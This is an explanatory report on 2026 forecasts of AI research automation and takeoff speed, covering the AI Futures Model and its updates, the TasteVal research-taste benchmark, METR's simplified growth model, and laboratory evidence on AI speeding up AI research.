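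Takeoff can be fast even without a taste-only singularity, because the full model lets the supply of chips grow. In the median case, tau / beta is 0.79, so by the formula for a growing stock of chips, each 1% of growth in training computation would eventually support 3.7% growth in software efficiency through taste alone. More chips would also allow more experiments. This is partly why the model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median, although only 17% of the simulations have a b that low.

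The calculation of b ignores the model's ceiling on taste. AI Futures Project says that the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. It also finds that fast takeoffs tend to come early, partly because the modellers assume that AI improving quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below AI 2027's.

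### Why the forecast moved by five years

With median parameters and faster doublings, the AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model puts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
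| Slower projected growth in computation and research staff | 1 year |
| Computation for experiments becomes a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year delay occurs because the new model includes the diminishing returns that the old one left out, and because it gives AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder a smaller effect on research. About half of the reduction in that effect comes from correcting the coding error in the old model, and the other half from a less optimistic way of estimating progress from today's systems to the superhuman coder.

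About three of the five years therefore come from changes to how the model represents research. New measurements of AI explain much less. The clearest example is that 80% time horizons grew more slowly than the old parameters predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years. If the old model uses a constant doubling time, its date is September 2028 and the total difference falls to three and a quarter years.

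### Which inputs matter most

According to the modellers' sensitivity analysis, the predicted date of the Automated Coder (AC) depends most on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The current doubling time and the time horizon an AC needs also matter a lot.

The time from an AC to superintelligence depends most on how quickly taste improves with effective compute. It is about five years in the median simulation with Lifland's parameters. Several other inputs can lengthen it to more than six and a half years:

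- the initial taste of an automated coder
- the difference in taste between median and top researchers
- the rate of software progress in 2024
- the effect of having less computation for experiments
- the maximum speed-up from unlimited coding
- the distance from a top AI researcher to AI that matches experts in every field

The time-horizon inputs seem to affect takeoff mainly by changing when it starts. In one test reported in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the horizon's doubling time shrank much more slowly, and the AC arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the initial doubling time to 9.5 months produced almost the same dates, December 2039 and February 2044. Late takeoffs are slower in the model because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo is unsure that this is right, because the many chips accumulated by then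 could instead make a late takeoff extremely fast.

### The updates of 2026

The published forecasts add personal judgement to the model's output. In December, Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and the wider economy.

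AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, mostly changed parameters. METR's enlarged set of tasks showed a faster trend, and new models continued it. Kokotajlo therefore shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an AC needs from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, this reduction brings the AC about six months closer. Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

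In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate what an AC needs. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

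| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed for an AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

The uplift an AC needs matters little here, which is an advantage over time horizons. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on its size is poor. The survey's average of 4 comes from employees' own estimates in April 2026, which Kokotajlo thinks are probably too high. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimates uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

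Kokotajlo got nearly the same AC date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. However, he chose the parameters for all three, and the modellers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The August update also changed the model to simulate the time needed to train a new AI system before the lab can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It corrected the model's assumption that AI was not yet contributing to today's rate of progress. That assumption had made the forecast AC date too early.

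Lifland and fellow modeller Brendan Halstead set their taste parameters partly in response to early results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of research taste. Lifland raised the assumed rate of taste improvement by about 10% and the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. With the other December values unchanged, these changes raise tau to about 0.29, so each taste-only doubling would take 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. Kokotajlo was already assuming faster improvement and left his values unchanged.

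The adjustments outside the model rest on judgement. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, partly because he thought the output was overconfident. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make takeoff last at least six months. The modellers chose to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it, so a forecaster who expects such action should expect later dates.

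AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November.

### Questions about research taste

Several people questioned how the model represents taste. One commenter doubted that a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. A few of the best researchers may set the direction for everyone else, so their influence could be far out of proportion to their number. The modellers agreed that another way of combining researchers' taste might be better and had planned to try one, but ran out of time. They also leave out the possibility that people and AI have complementary strengths.

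The same commenter asked whether taste keeps growing exponentially with each standard deviation. If it does, and the best human is about three standard deviations above the median and 3.7 times as good, an AI nine standard deviations above would be 3.7 cubed, or about 50, times as good. The modellers replied that the ceiling slows growth well above the human range. Within the human range, a survey of 12 people suggested that each standard deviation improves taste by about the same proportion at the top as lower down. The survey is small and doesn't cover the superhuman range, where the model depends most on the assumption.

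Another commenter described taste as knowledge that researchers gain by running experiments and gradually lose as the field moves on. In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute. If the commenter is right, an AI that moves quickly into unfamiliar research might need many more experiments to keep its taste up to date, and a shortage of chips would slow its gains in taste as well as its testing.

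### TasteVal

P-Zero Research published the finished test in October 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same separate coding agent runs the experiments in every test, which largely separates taste from coding skill. Each attempt has 40 hours of computation on a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

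The main measure is how much less computation a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Since each attempt runs one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means the same progress in half the time. Doubling research taste in the AI Futures Model has a similar effect.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores relative to the expert doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. These results can both hold if scores rise quickly at first and then level off, because a researcher with slightly better judgement can then reach the expert's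 final score much sooner without ending far above it.

#### Effect on the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August parameters by relating taste to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures AI's general ability. In TasteVal, taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points, compared with about every 8 under Kokotajlo's parameters.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
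|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

A 51% chance of a taste-only singularity implies a median b of about 1. Replacing 8 points with 4.6 lowers that median to roughly 2^(4.6/8 − 1), or 0.74. This is close to the value in AI 2027, so one measurement could reverse most of the move towards slower takeoff.

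The measurement is too uncertain to justify that yet. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes Kokotajlo's existing value. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, because the results depend on the assumptions that the recent trend continues and that taste improves equally fast in large-scale research.

They also tried the new rate in the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which left out research taste. If AI directs all research, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of returns to researcher quality. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

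#### What TasteVal does not measure

TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, so it does not test how well they choose problems. Its tasks also have quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models each fell by about half, so the test may overstate how good AI's taste is without overstating how fast it improves. With only four tasks, however, neither fall was statistically significant.

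None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. Working for forty hours on one chip may favour combining known methods. Models showed one clear weakness compared with the best experts, who measured random variation between runs before deciding whether an improvement was real. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

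Other tests suggest AI is further behind at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The AI proposals matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. That test may penalise good ideas that nobody pursued, but both results cast doubt on applying TasteVal's growth rate to taste as a whole. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, the 88% chance of a taste-only singularity is too high.

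## METR's simplified model in 2026, and evidence on its main assumptions

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, and its forecast dates depend heavily on how time horizons will grow. In February 2026, METR published a research note by Thomas Kwa that tests how much of the forecast still holds in a model with eight parameters and no time horizons.

### Two equations

The first equation is the usual growth law with two research inputs:

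growth rate of S = constant × S^(−beta) × (L / (1 − f))^alpha × C^zeta

L is the number of human researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 75% of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. The note assumes that no task can substitute for another and that automated tasks never delay the rest, so automation has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 1 / (1 − f).

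The second equation links AI's share of the work to effective compute:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI does half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The note usually gives the inverse, 1/v, which measures how slow automation is. When 1/v is 2.85, the middle of the note's range, effective compute must grow 17-fold to raise AI's share of tasks from 50% to 73%, and about 500,000-fold to raise it from 50% to 99%.

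### Priors and calibration

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI did in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty exponent (beta) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to all research inputs (alpha + zeta) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Research staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
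| Computation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The fivefold growth rate determines the constant in the first equation, and the starting value of f determines E. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the whole project, calls the ranges educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around. The near-term path for compute agrees with Epoch AI's estimates. Testing the model on earlier years would show little, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

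### What the note leaves out

In METR's simplified model, AI never does all the research, so people always limit its pace, whereas in the AI Futures Model AI eventually does all the coding. The simplified model also has no separate term for research taste, which drives takeoff in the AI Futures Model after coding is automated. It therefore forecasts when AI will do most AI research, but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

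These omissions rule out software-only acceleration. When f is close to 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, 1 / (1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the growth law becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(alpha × v − beta)

Progress accelerates only if alpha × v is greater than beta. Under the priors, the largest possible value of alpha × v is about 0.23, and the smallest possible beta is 0.3.

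Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, but one simplification makes the model less conservative. The note sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation to 1, so enough computation can make up for any shortage of researchers. In the larger model, the elasticity is slightly below 1.

### Results and sensitivity

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032 according to the note's summary, but mid-2032 according to a later passage. By 2035, the model projects that software efficiency will have risen by a factor of 10^3 to 10^8 and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

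Research output here means the combined effect of labour and computation, before allowing for harder problems. The next table shows how much that allowance matters. Its values come from the note's equations, with every input except beta set to the middle of its range.

| Beta | 99% automation | Research output at the start of 2035 | Gain in S by then | Yearly growth of S by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
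| 0.3 | Early 2030 | 1,500-fold | 10^10 | 10-fold |
| 0.65 | Early 2033 | 590-fold | 44,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | Mid-2035 | 450-fold | 1,300-fold | 1.75-fold |

With beta at 0.65, software improves more slowly in 2035 than in 2026, even with 590 times as much research output. With beta at 0.3, its continuous growth rate in 2035 is about 1.4 times the 2026 rate, and the total gain exceeds the range the note gives for most simulations.

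In METR's sensitivity analysis, a higher beta and slower automation delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Raising only beta, to 0.9, still gives a date in 2034. By the note's figures, slow automation alone delays the date past 2036 if 1/v is above 3.6, which is well within the prior, although Kwa argues that such a late date would also need a high beta. With the other inputs at their midpoints, raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 moves the date from the end of 2028 to early 2038, a wider range than beta produces.

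AI's help with research has little effect on the forecast date of 99% automation. In the middle case, research output rises 590-fold. Growth in computation contributes a factor of about 110, automation a factor of 3, and extra staff the rest. If automation did not speed up research at all, the date would be only about nine months later. The forecast depends mostly on growth in computation, which raises research output and enlarges training runs.

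### Criticism and Kwa's answers

One of the AI Futures modellers thought the note was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Another critic warned that a narrow range can mislead readers if the uncertainty is in the assumptions instead. Kwa replied that artificially widening the range would not help, because a modeller's overall view usually differs from the model's output due to factors the model leaves out.

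The main disagreement was over whether to base forecasts on uplift instead of time horizons. The AI Futures modeller doubted that uplift data would give tighter forecasts. Kwa answered that even rough guesses limit how slow automation can be. If AI did at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the ratio f / (1 − f) rose at least 2.4-fold. If effective compute grew 45-fold over that year, as Kwa assumed here, 1/v can be at most about 4.3, which excludes almost nothing in the prior. If it grew 13-fold, the rate implied by the note's own assumptions, the limit is 2.9. Interpreting the evidence on automation therefore requires a good measure of software progress. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

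A third commenter added research bottlenecks to the model and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years, and that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of computation mattered more. Kwa agreed about the curve and asked for ideas on how to measure it. The note's argument for an S-shaped curve is that, once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. That is plausible, but the last few per cent of research may be unusually hard to automate.

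### The rate of software progress

The first of the note's two main uncertainties is how to measure software progress. The note uses a fivefold rate, which is between the threefold estimate that many modellers took from earlier work and Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold.

The starting rate hardly matters if beta stays the same. Using a tenfold rate in the middle case brings 99% automation forward by less than five months, and using a threefold rate delays it by about as much. But a different rate should also change the estimate of beta. When growth is steady, beta equals the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of S. If research input had been growing at the pace the note assumes until 2029, before counting automation, the results would be:

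| Yearly growth of S | Implied beta | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.73 | Early 2034 |
| 5-fold | 0.5 | Late 2031 |
| 10-fold | 0.35 | Early 2030 |

The competing estimates of past software progress therefore produce dates about four years apart in this model. This calculation attributes all measured progress to research. If some of it came from larger training runs, as the evidence on scale dependence suggests, beta would be higher and the dates later.

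### How much of the research AI does

The second uncertainty is how effective compute translates into automation. The note suggests several ways to estimate AI's current share of the work, including records of how researchers use coding agents. METR (2026) prototyped this approach with 5,305 such records from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only the tasks people gave to AI, so they overstate its effect on a whole job.

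Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from a laboratory. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true increase in the polled staff's output was somewhat below fourfold.

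Kwa (2026) tried to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they become 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. This estimate hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If substitution is difficult, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce so much extra code, which frees a lot of time for other work, while a smaller speed-up explains the same output if substitution is easy.

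The weaker assumption is that new code is worth as much as old code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for tools they barely need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, as METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers roughly suggests, uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

Even a 2.5-fold speedup would put Anthropic well ahead of the simplified model. In the AI Futures Model, working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to having about six times as many people. By that conversion, AI would have been doing about 84% of research tasks in mid-2026, two years before the simplified model's middle case reaches that level. Starting the simplified model from 84% in mid-2026 would bring 99% automation forward to about 2030.

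Evidence on original research suggests a lower share. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The study tested only one technique, but it supports the view that an AI can write most of the code while people still supply the most important ideas.

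### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and forecasters disagree widely about how much this limits AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It puts the figure for the AI Futures Model at about eight. Anthropic says a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which implies a speedup of about 40 times. Kwa uses an exponent of 0.55 on labour, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested, and this implies a speedup of 3.5 times.

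| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Pace of progress if researchers are 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's exponent | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Model | 8 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 1.2 |

*The last column assumes that each estimate implies a constant exponent on labour.*

This explains how Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its overall progress, even though its staff said they were working several times as fast. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's conversion and thinks a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double progress.

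### Reports from the laboratories

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI wrote most of Google's production code and was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts can be true if AI has become essential to research that is also getting harder, or if its effect grew after the report. Faster releases may also reflect how a company organises its work.

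METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, is evidence in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the simplified model. With the model's middle value for alpha, 0.21, automation can double the pace of research only if it is equivalent to having about 26 times as many researchers, which means AI does 96% of the tasks. Either AI's share of tasks was far above the note's forecast for 2026, or labour matters more than it does in the note's model. The low end of METR's interval, a speed-up of 1.3, would fit the model much better.

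METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted the information because the information could help other developers move faster.

### What a speed-up implies about beta

A speed-up observed soon after AI starts helping mostly reflects how much research input has risen and how strongly progress responds to it. Beta determines how quickly the benefit fades, so measuring it takes longer. Suppose S has been growing steadily at fivefold a year, and AI then doubles effective research input and keeps it at twice the old trend. The growth rate of S would exceed its old value by:

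| Time since the doubling | Beta of 0.3 | Beta of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 65% | 29% |
| 1 year | 45% | 11% |

These cases would be hard to distinguish with an estimate as imprecise as METR's, which has an interval from 1.3 to 3. In practice, AI's help also keeps increasing, which hides the fading. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence for a lower beta, because the period is short and research inputs were growing throughout it.

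Google's finding is just as hard to interpret. AI may have added little to research input, or it may have added a lot while a high beta cancelled the gain. A shortage of computation for experiments could also produce the same result.

A laboratory could narrow the range by recording staff, AI labour and experiments alongside the resulting gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks several of these, including agent use relative to labour costs, the number of experiments and a capability index. Researchers would have to remove the effect of larger training runs before estimating beta from such an index. Otherwise, a capability gain from more chips would look like evidence that software had become easier to improve.
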